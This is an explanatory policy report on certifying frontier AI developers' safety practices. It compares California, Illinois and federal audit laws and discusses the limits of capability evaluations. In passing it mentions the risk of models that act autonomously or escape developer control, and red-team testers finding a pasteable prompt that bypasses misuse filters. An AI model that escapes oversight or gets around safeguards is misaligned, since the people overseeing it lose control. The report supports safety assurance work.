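# Certifying the Safety Practices of Frontier AI Developers While Evaluation Science Is Immature

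## What does it mean to certify a safety practice?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. Elevators and medical devices have been subject to certification for decades. Lawmakers in several American states now want similar checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems and on those companies' measures to prevent serious harm. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, creates a voluntary scheme of independent assessment, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, one of three state laws that John Bailey compares in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A certifier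 is an outside body that checks a developer or model against written criteria and states a verdict. In American bills, it is often called an independent verification organization, or IVO.

Nobody has settled what certification should require. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and that experts agree on little about the key risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while governments that wait may leave the public exposed. Certifiers face the same dilemma on a smaller scale. A certificate based on a poor test can make that test seem more reliable than it is, but without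 certificates the public has to rely mostly on the developer's word.

### Frontier models and what developers promise about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than a year behind the best. California's legislature used computation instead. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer can look up how much computation it used. Ability is harder to measure but more closely related to the danger. A computation threshold also goes out of date, so the legislature told a state department to recommend updates every year.

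A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover several topics, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. The legislature let each company set its own thresholds for deciding that a model could cause a catastrophe.

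Most frameworks rely on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes the usual routine. Staff test the model against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards such as refusal training or misuse filters, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer ends up claiming either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that it has the ability and the safeguards contain it.

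### Testing, auditing and certifying

People who discuss AI use "testing," "auditing" and "certifying" almost interchangeably, but standards bodies distinguish them. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object by following a procedure. A laboratory that reports that a model solved 31 of 40 hacking exercises has tested it, but the result alone doesn't establish whether 31 is too many. Auditing means gathering information about an object and judging how far it fulfills requirements set beforehand. An auditor might find that a developer ran the hacking exercises two weeks after release, although its framework required them before release. Certifying means that an independent body decides that the object fulfills the requirements and commits to that decision in a statement,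 which it can later suspend or withdraw.

Usage in AI is looser. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" to mean both checking a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards, provided that the auditor has deep access to non-public information.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a requirement may be "detailed or general", so a body can certify against something quite vague without misusing the term. A statement of certification carries no legal guarantee unless a legislature adds one. ISO/IEC also reserve "verification" for claims about past events or results already obtained, and use "validation" for checking whether a claim about a future use is plausible. Because most safety claims are about the future, the public largely wants an independent verification organization to do validation, which is harder.

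### Claim, criterion, evidence, verdict

When a certifier assesses a fire door, the claim is that the door will hold back a fire for half an hour. The criterion is the written test used to judge that claim, which specifies the furnace, the temperatures and what counts as a breach. The evidence is the record of a test burn. The verdict is a pass or a fail, and it applies to one design of door.

Accountants use the same four parts when they give independent opinions on matters other than past financial accounts. They follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its example of customer satisfaction shows why the choice of criterion matters. One evaluator might count the complaints that a shop resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. They could easily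 reach opposite conclusions about the same shop, even if both report their figures honestly.

Evidence varies in quantity and quality, and the IAASB warns practitioners to expect less objective evidence when the information concerns the future. Verdicts also vary in strength. In a "reasonable assurance" engagement, the practitioner gives a positive opinion on the claim. In a "limited assurance" engagement, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

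Under the IAASB's rule, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. A certifier therefore cannot get around a crude criterion by offering only limited assurance and saying so, even when the science is immature. The rule makes sense because, if the property being assessed is undefined, a reader learns no more from a long search for it than from a quick one.

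### What makes a criterion suitable

ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. A practitioner must check that the criteria have them before accepting the work, and must consider withdrawing if the criteria later turn out to lack them. The failures in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Mark | Meaning in ISAE 3000 | How a criterion for an AI developer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
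| Relevance | The result helps the intended users make decisions | The certifier counts the pages of the safety framework |
| Completeness | The result omits no factor that could reasonably change those decisions | The certifier checks the public chatbot and ignores a version without filters that some customers receive |
| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Safeguards must be "adequate", with no scale of adequacy |
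| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The developer picks the test questions after seeing which ones its model refuses |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | The certifier publishes a bare score on a private test |

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. "The system is safe" is too vague because it doesn't specify who is safe, from which dangers, or how often the system may fail. Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits algorithms, makes the same point about fairness in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Brown writes that no one can audit "the system is fair", but an auditor can check that a system's selection rates for different demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance under a named standard. A similar claim about safety might be: "On March 3 the released version of the model refused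 at least 980 of the 1,000 requests on list L, scored under rubric R." An auditor can determine whether that claim is true, but it covers only one version, one day and one list, and leaves out most of what a worried reader would mean by "safe".

Narrowing a claim in this way is legitimate. When suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB allows the practitioner to report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. The IAASB also suggests asking whether the report leaves out less favorable matters, which is good advice when the party being examined chooses the aspect.

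Brown believes that the accountants' rules are ready for AI but that the criteria are missing. The evidence comes from the independent audits of very large online platforms that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. Auditors could handle the questions about procedure, but they found hardly any criteria for the actual behavior of the algorithms, so each firm had to write its own. BABL AI lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 in those audits, so Brown is not a neutral judge of how well the standard worked. Brown's account of the missing criteria is probably more reliable, because an advocate would find the shortage awkward to admit.

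### Concrete and meaningful

A criterion is concrete if two competent certifiers with the same access to the same developer would reach the same verdict. It is meaningful if developers who pass are less likely to cause serious harm than developers who fail.

Concreteness is close to what the IAASB calls reliability, but meaningfulness has no exact equivalent among its five characteristics of suitable criteria. Relevance concerns users' decisions, and the IAASB defines a "meaningful" level of assurance as one that raises users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. A certificate could raise confidence while the risk stayed the same, leaving people who relied on it worse off. Practitioners may presume that criteria set out in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, but a legislature can also write a poor test.

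The two properties can come apart, as four invented criteria show:

- "No single employee can export the model's weights; every export needs a second person's approval." This is both concrete and meaningful. A certifier can try an export and read the logs, and the control makes theft by one insider harder.
- "Before release, the developer put at least 500 cybersecurity questions to the model." This is concrete without being meaningful. Anyone can count to 500, and a developer passes whatever the answers were.
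- "Skilled testers made a serious attempt to defeat the safeguards and found only minor weaknesses." This is meaningful but not concrete. A developer that deserves to pass is probably safer than one that does not, but certifiers will differ over "serious" and "minor".
- "The developer takes a responsible approach to safety." This is neither.

The third case is less stable than it looks. If certifiers differ so much that the verdict depends mainly on who was hired, passing no longer indicates lower risk, because careless developers pass too. Developers who can choose their certifier will choose a lenient one. A vague criterion stays meaningful only as long as certifiers apply it well and have no incentive to be lenient.

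Criteria can also be process-based or outcome-based. A process-based criterion concerns what the developer does, such as running certain tests or keeping certain records. An example is "Test the misuse filter before every release." An outcome-based criterion concerns the results, such as a measured failure rate or the absence of a kind of harm. It might require that the filter miss at most one attack request in a thousand. Procedures are easier to check because they leave a paper trail, but Brown points out that a company with excellent governance documents can still release a hiring model that produces biased results. There is always a danger of box-ticking, in which a developer meets the letter of a criterion without lowering the risk it was written to lower. Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure the rate of rare catastrophes by waiting for them to happen.

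### A claim that no one can certify yet

A developer could well announce that its safeguards stop its model from giving unskilled people material help with cyberattacks. This claim is far more specific than "the system is safe".

Two certifiers test the claim. One recruits 60 office workers who have never programmed, gives half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and asks everyone to break into a practice network. Both groups do equally badly, so the certifier passes the claim. The other certifier hires specialists to hunt for wording that gets past the filters. After four days they find a prompt that works and that anyone could paste, so this certifier fails the claim. The certifiers reached different verdicts without either making a mistake, because almost every word of the claim can be interpreted in more than one way.

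"Unskilled" could describe someone who has never opened a terminal or someone who can follow an online tutorial. "Material help" needs a baseline. California's SB 53 offers one by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A certifier who instead compared the model with downloadable rival models would find less extra help, and might pass a model that would fail under the SB 53 baseline. "Cyberattacks" could mean anything from a fake invoice to the shutdown of a hospital. The legal definition doesn't help much here because its wording covers attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, while the concern is a person directing the model.

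"Stop" is the hardest part of the claim to certify, because no finite test can show that something never happens. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence bound of about 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, a million real attempts would produce 10,000 successes. Even this bound assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones, and attackers change their methods when the old ones fail.

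Two certifiers could agree on every definition and still share a test with poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. For example, testers often gauge hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string of text on a computer system. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises capture real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

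The developer could fix the claim by rewriting it: "Between March 1 and March 14, with version 2.3 of the filters running, the model supplied working attack code for no more than 5 of the 1,000 requests on a sealed list, as scored by two graders using a written rubric." This version is concrete, or nearly so, but it is meaningful only if the list resembles what attackers type, if working code is what unskilled people lack, and if the filters stay as they were in March. Establishing those three conditions takes research, however carefully the claim is worded.

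### Why private certifiers?

Somebody must turn broad aims into criteria, and the proposals for state-authorized private certifiers are largely about who should do it. Their chief promoter is Fathom, a policy organization listed as the bill's source in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an unsigned handout filed with the Minnesota House of Representatives, describes an arrangement in which government chooses the outcomes after hearing from the public, and licensed IVOs write the technical criteria and check the developers who volunteer. Legal scholars call this a regulatory market. The stated reasons are that legislators lack the technical knowledge, that statutes change too slowly, and that a seal of approval would give careful companies a commercial advantage. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that with private auditors,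 the public would not have to rely on companies to assess themselves, or on government alone for expertise and speed. Anton Leicht was unconvinced by the 2025 version of SB 813, which offered certified developers a shield against tort claims. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Leicht recalled that private rating agencies gave good marks to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and warned that officials who delegate these assessments may lose the ability to make them. That warning matters most where criteria are vague, because the state then has little basis for checking a certifier's verdict.

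## What do current laws and bills ask certifiers to check?

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains a single promise about biological weapons. Before each release, staff will ask the model 200 questions about laboratory technique and switch on a filter if it answers more than 150 correctly. An outside body could audit compliance with that promise by reading the test logs, the score sheet and the filter's settings, and most competent auditors would reach the same answer. It could also assess the promise's adequacy by asking whether 200 questions reveal what a determined amateur could do with the model, why the line is at 150, and whether the filter works. Competent assessors could easily disagree about adequacy.

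A developer can pass a compliance audit and fail an assessment of adequacy, or the reverse. It complies if it keeps a weak promise, even one that does little to reduce risk, whereas running a demanding test two days late breaks its framework but may still leave it safe. Compliance audits can also encourage developers to promise less, because each extra commitment is another they could be found to have broken. This matters where developers write their own rules, as they do under California's SB 53. A compliance audit is fairly concrete, but passing it indicates lower risk only if the framework is sound. An assessment of adequacy addresses the risk directly but requires a benchmark, and there is no agreed one.

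### California's two standards, and their removal

The successive versions of SB 813 show that it began as a plan for certifying models. In its 2025 form, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant needed a plan to ensure acceptable mitigation of risk from the models it certified. The plan had to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, "malign persuasion" and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The organization would write its own requirements, certify models against them and decertify any model that fell short.

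By its July 1, 2026 hearing in the Assembly's privacy committee, the bill assigned the writing of criteria to the state. The committee's analysis describes a new seven-member commission, with seats for AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the Attorney General. The commission would publish two kinds of standard. Auditors could use a "minimum compliance standard" to determine whether an AI system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard", meant for companies that wanted to show more, would require a system to go substantially beyond the minimum, incorporate emerging best practices and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" that promote safety. IVOs, which committee staff called "effectively super-auditors", would apply the advanced standard.

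The commission had to include criteria on six matters in the advanced standard:

- how safe, effective, reliable, secure and robust the system is in operation;
- which risks someone could reasonably foresee from its development, use or misuse;
- whether the measures against those risks are adequate;
- whether the system has reached and kept an "appropriate" level of risk, given its purpose, its likely uses and misuses, the people it affects, and how severe and likely the harms are;
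- whether it needs monitoring or reassessment after release;
- whether the responsible company has put appropriate internal safety protocols in place and followed them.

Most items on this list concern adequacy. Only the last resembles a compliance check, and even it requires the protocols to be "appropriate". Someone still had to write criteria for each item, because certifiers could not be relied on to agree about an appropriate level of risk without further instructions. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, accepted a committee amendment that called for "objective and clearly defined" criteria on every item. A public body would therefore have had to decide what level of risk is appropriate and publish its answer. The bill also let the commission run voluntary pilot programs to test whether its standards worked.

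Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both standards. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 votes to 0 on August 30, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9. The signed law gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a process for designating IVOs. The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant:

- its ability to assess the risks of an AI system and identify metrics for doing so;
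- its technical staff;
- its handling of conflicts of interest;
- its independence from the companies it assesses.

An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each applicant submits the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, and none of the four criteria concerns how safe a system has to be.

The July bill would have required a public commission to work out what adequate safety means, a question that remains unsolved, and private assessors would have applied its answer. Under the signed law, each IVO proposes its own answer, and the agency decides whether the IVO is fit to give one. The two certifiers who reached opposite verdicts on the cyberattack claim could both win designation, since both could have expert staff, clean finances and a documented method. A developer could then hire whichever it preferred.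 The ban on result-dependent fees would not prevent this, because a lenient IVO could be rewarded with later contracts.

The agency could still narrow the range of methods. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. McNerney's office expects the rules to ensure that IVOs use credible methodologies, and the agency could write designation criteria that exclude weak ones. But the law contains no test for recognizing a weak metric. One ground for suspending an IVO is failing to follow "appropriate standards", which the statute does not name.

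A reasonable argument for the change is that if nobody knows the right metric, a seven-member commission would not have known it either, and several IVOs trying different methods might learn faster than one official body. Each IVO must file a yearly summary of its standards and methodologies, so outsiders will be able to compare them, though IVOs may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material. An IVO files its first summary no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the agency uses all the time it has, the first will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

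A late change to one definition also shifted the focus of audits away from the model. A previous draft defined a "covered AI audit" as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The signed law defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could complete such an audit without testing the model. An IVO does not have to perform these audits, and no company has to undergo one or hire an IVO. The law does not provide for a certificate or a passing grade, although a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence.

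The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the conduct of auditors. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A registered auditor may not examine a company in which it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules.

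AB 1405 also requires the auditor to give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's provisions. A reader can learn from this statement that a registered auditor claims to have followed the rules on independence, but not whether the model is dangerous.

A 2025 version of California's SB 53 included a simpler check, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to assess whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The legislature dropped that provision before passing the bill, but Illinois has since enacted a similar one.

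### Illinois audits compliance

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's audit mandate in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law, SB 315, applies to developers above the same $500 million revenue line as SB 53 and requires much the same framework. It also makes them hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the measure. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and produces a report that, in the California committee's summary, must contain:

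- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for complying better;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry them out and given them real power;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
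- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The last four items help a reader judge the audit. The first three concern the developer, but none requires the auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds are too high or its tests too easy. Even the recommendations are about how to comply better. The assessment of internal controls comes closest to a judgment of adequacy. For example, an auditor might find that the executive in charge of safety has no authority to delay a release, which would be a serious weakness regardless of the commitments in the framework.

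Auditors can also disagree about compliance. One might call a late test a material deviation, while another might call it a scheduling error at a company that had "substantially complied". But both would agree on what happened, and a reader could see the explanation. State officials can obtain the report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

Auditors in Illinois must work in a manner "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, such language refers to established rules and a licensed profession that applies them. Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, complained in a letter opposing AB 1405 that AI auditing has neither. They called its ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacked comprehensive audit procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct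 and the resources for such complicated work. Opponents of an auditing bill have an obvious reason to say this, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, told the same committee that there were no consistent requirements for safety testing and no reliable standards for who is qualified to do it. The gap is probably real, since groups that want different things both describe it.

A compliance audit can follow existing general assurance rules, such as ISAE 3000, and take its criteria from the statute and the developer's framework. An auditor does not need a science of dangerous capabilities to establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Judging whether the test was worth running would require that science, but SB 315 does not ask for that judgment.

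The shortage of qualified people is harder to get around. SB 315 has no system for licensing or overseeing auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so the company hiring the auditor largely decides who is competent. Other states have considered licensing. Virginia's legislature did so this year but settled for a study.

### Congress and the question of adequacy

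The federal proposals go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The same IVO would verify that the developer complied with its framework and assess whether the framework and procedures achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

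The first of these checks would come within a year of enactment and the rest every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Each report would cover the developer's compliance, the adequacy of its framework, its internal controls and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists the dangers the sponsors had in mind: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. It justifies using private bodies because they are more agile than a federal regulator. Under this draft, an IVO could find a developer's commitments inadequate even if the developer had kept them all, which no auditor in Illinois has a mandate to do.

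Obernolte and Trahan then separated the two jobs in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, having developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, measured over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

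Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer, including the very large ones, would hire a third party each year to audit compliance with its own framework. The auditor would not need a license, but would need demonstrated competence and could have no financial interest in the developer. The required report is nearly the same as in Illinois, but the audit is narrower in one respect. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, which includes the duty to have a proper framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the auditor would only compare the developer's conduct with its published framework.

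Each very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO, mainly to assess whether its framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate. The IVO would do this continually and report at least every six months. It would cover risks from models that the company uses only internally as well as those it releases. If the IVO found a weakness, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to sign an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The IVO would also determine whether the developer followed its own framework, and the developer would have to include that determination in a summary it sends to the government.

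The adequacy check covers fewer companies than in the June draft, because the FRONTIER Act raises the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion and adds a spending test. The Act also narrows the definition of catastrophe by requiring the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, which the June draft did not. An IVO would look for one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. A thousand smaller thefts committed with the model's help would not count, even if the losses totaled more than $1 billion.

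### A benchmark that needs numbers nobody has

The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. The Trahan office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill calls this the benchmark for IVO assessment. It is the most explicit pass mark in any of these texts. On its face, it is a simple comparison in which the IVO multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, then checks whether the benefits are larger.

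Two IVOs could apply this benchmark to the same model and reach opposite results. In a hypothetical case, both agree that the model will bring $30 billion in benefits over the next year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of a catastrophe in that year at 1 percent, so the expected loss is $10 billion and the developer passes. The other puts it at 5 percent, so the expected loss is $50 billion and the developer fails. Neither IVO can show that the other is wrong, because there is no record of past catastrophes to check the estimates against. They may not even agree on the benefits, which for a general-purpose model could range from faster drug research to better spreadsheets. The benchmark also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits doubled to $60 billion, the developer would pass under both estimates without improving any safeguards.

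The bill leaves the methods largely to the IVOs. An applicant for a license would have to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, wording that also appears in California's signed law. But the federal government would keep more control than California does. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for assessments and could consult expert panels on particular risks. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level.

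The Under Secretary would find it very hard to make that finding honestly, because it means concluding that a private firm's methods can ensure something that no known test can establish. A strict official might license nobody. The adequacy check would then never begin, because a very large developer has no duty to retain an IVO until the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. A lenient official could treat the finding as a formality, which would in practice leave the choice of criteria to the IVOs, as in California.

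The bill would put some pressure on IVOs to improve their methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This would discourage leniency, but it might also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If officials regularly gave that work to a second IVO, they would learn how often two certifiers reach the same verdict on the same developer, which nobody knows today.

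In June 2026, Anthropic proposed another way to judge adequacy, and the California committee quotes the proposal at length. An independent evaluator would review the developer's own risk report and publish its view of the report's rigor and any disagreement with the key claims. The evaluator would not need a fixed benchmark, but the public would have to interpret a critique instead of getting a pass or fail result.

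Neither federal text was law as of September. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If passed, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on the auditing of frontier developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that clause targets.

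### The texts side by side

| Law or bill | Who writes the criteria | What the certifier checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as heard July 1, 2026 | A state commission | Whether a system meets state law (minimum standard) or substantially exceeds it, with "demonstrable outcomes" (advanced standard) | No fixed interval; voluntary |
| California SB 813, as signed | Each IVO proposes its own metrics and methods; a state agency sets the criteria for becoming an IVO | The risks of an AI system, as the IVO chooses to measure them | No fixed interval; voluntary |
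| California AB 1405, signed | The legislature and a state agency, for auditors' conduct only | No added test of the model or developer; the auditor attests that the audit followed the law | At each covered audit; registration mandatory from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315, signed | The legislature lists the topics; the developer writes the framework | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Every year |
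| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | The developer writes the framework; the draft sets a general benchmark for adequacy | Compliance and adequacy | Within one year of enactment, then every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit of large and very large developers | The developer writes the framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Compliance with the framework, and internal controls | Every year |
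| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment of very large developers | The bill sets a benefit-against-risk benchmark; the IVO proposes methods; a federal official approves them | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

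## What can tests of frontier models establish today?

An IVO judging a developer's safeguards under the FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on tests of the developer's models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, has considered whether such tests could support certification. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, describes evaluation science as "too nascent" for outside evaluators to give confident assurances that a system is safe.

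The institute does think tests have other uses. An outside tester can check what a company claims about its model and show the developer which attacks get past its safeguards. A government can also learn from repeated tests that a dangerous ability is growing. AISI has tested many more models since then, but it still has doubts about assurance. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) noted that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

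### How testers build a capability evaluation

Suppose a certifier wants to know whether a model could help a novice shut down a hospital's computers. The certifier can't test this on a real hospital, so it needs substitute tasks. AISI derives its tasks from a risk model, an account of the steps that lead from an ability to a harm. Here the novice would have to find a weakness, break in, reach the critical machines and disable them. The certifier might set a capture-the-flag exercise for each step.

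The choice of tasks can make test results misleading in several ways. AISI found that scores vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that fails at one kind of hacking may do well at another that the test left out. Experts who write prompts may include knowledge that novices lack, so AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. If an exercise is already on the internet, the model may have learned the solution in training.

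Once the tasks exist, testers have to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar problems and build "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools or work through a problem in stages. They also need a version of the model without refusal training, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability. AISI uses all of these methods, but says it is still far from being able to claim that it gets nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers refine their prompts on the same exercises that they use for the final test.

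Scoring a capture-the-flag exercise is easy, because the model either finds the hidden string or doesn't. Written advice about laboratory technique is harder to score. AISI has experts write a rubric, uses a language model to grade the answers, and calibrates that grader against scores from human experts. Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline. A result of 60 percent looks alarming if specialists score 50 percent, but much less so if anyone with a search engine scores 80. The baseline depends on how long the human participants get, whether they can use the internet, and whether they have a reason to try hard.

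The inference from the test to real use is often the weakest step. A practice network may have nobody defending it, and a real attacker may have months to prepare. Human uplift studies come closer to real use because they compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as web search. These studies are slow and hard to design, so testers cannot run one for every danger.

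Trials with human participants can also produce results that support different conclusions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used its Claude Mythos 5.2 model for difficult scientific tasks. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings suggest that the model helped substantially, even though the low feasibility scores suggest that the resulting plans would not work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have crossed it.

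Testers also have to work quickly. AISI's automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Full expert testing and uplift studies can take several more weeks, so AISI reserves them for models whose earlier results cause concern. The institute does not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones. If a quick test misses a dangerous ability, perhaps nobody will run the slower test that would have found it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time with models before release.

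### Benchmarks with contested definitions

A certifier could try to use published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, instead of designing its own tests. The largest recent review of their construct validity is not encouraging. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

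About 78 percent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 48 percent of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or chance.

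The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other. When pairs of them examined the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on the "kappa" scale, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Bean and colleagues reviewed only academic benchmarks. The private tests that AISI and developers use for dangerous abilities may be better, but a new IVO without its own tests would probably have to start from the academic ones.

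Even a carefully built measure can be hard to turn into a pass mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that required new safeguards after every tenfold increase would therefore require them after very different amounts of progress.

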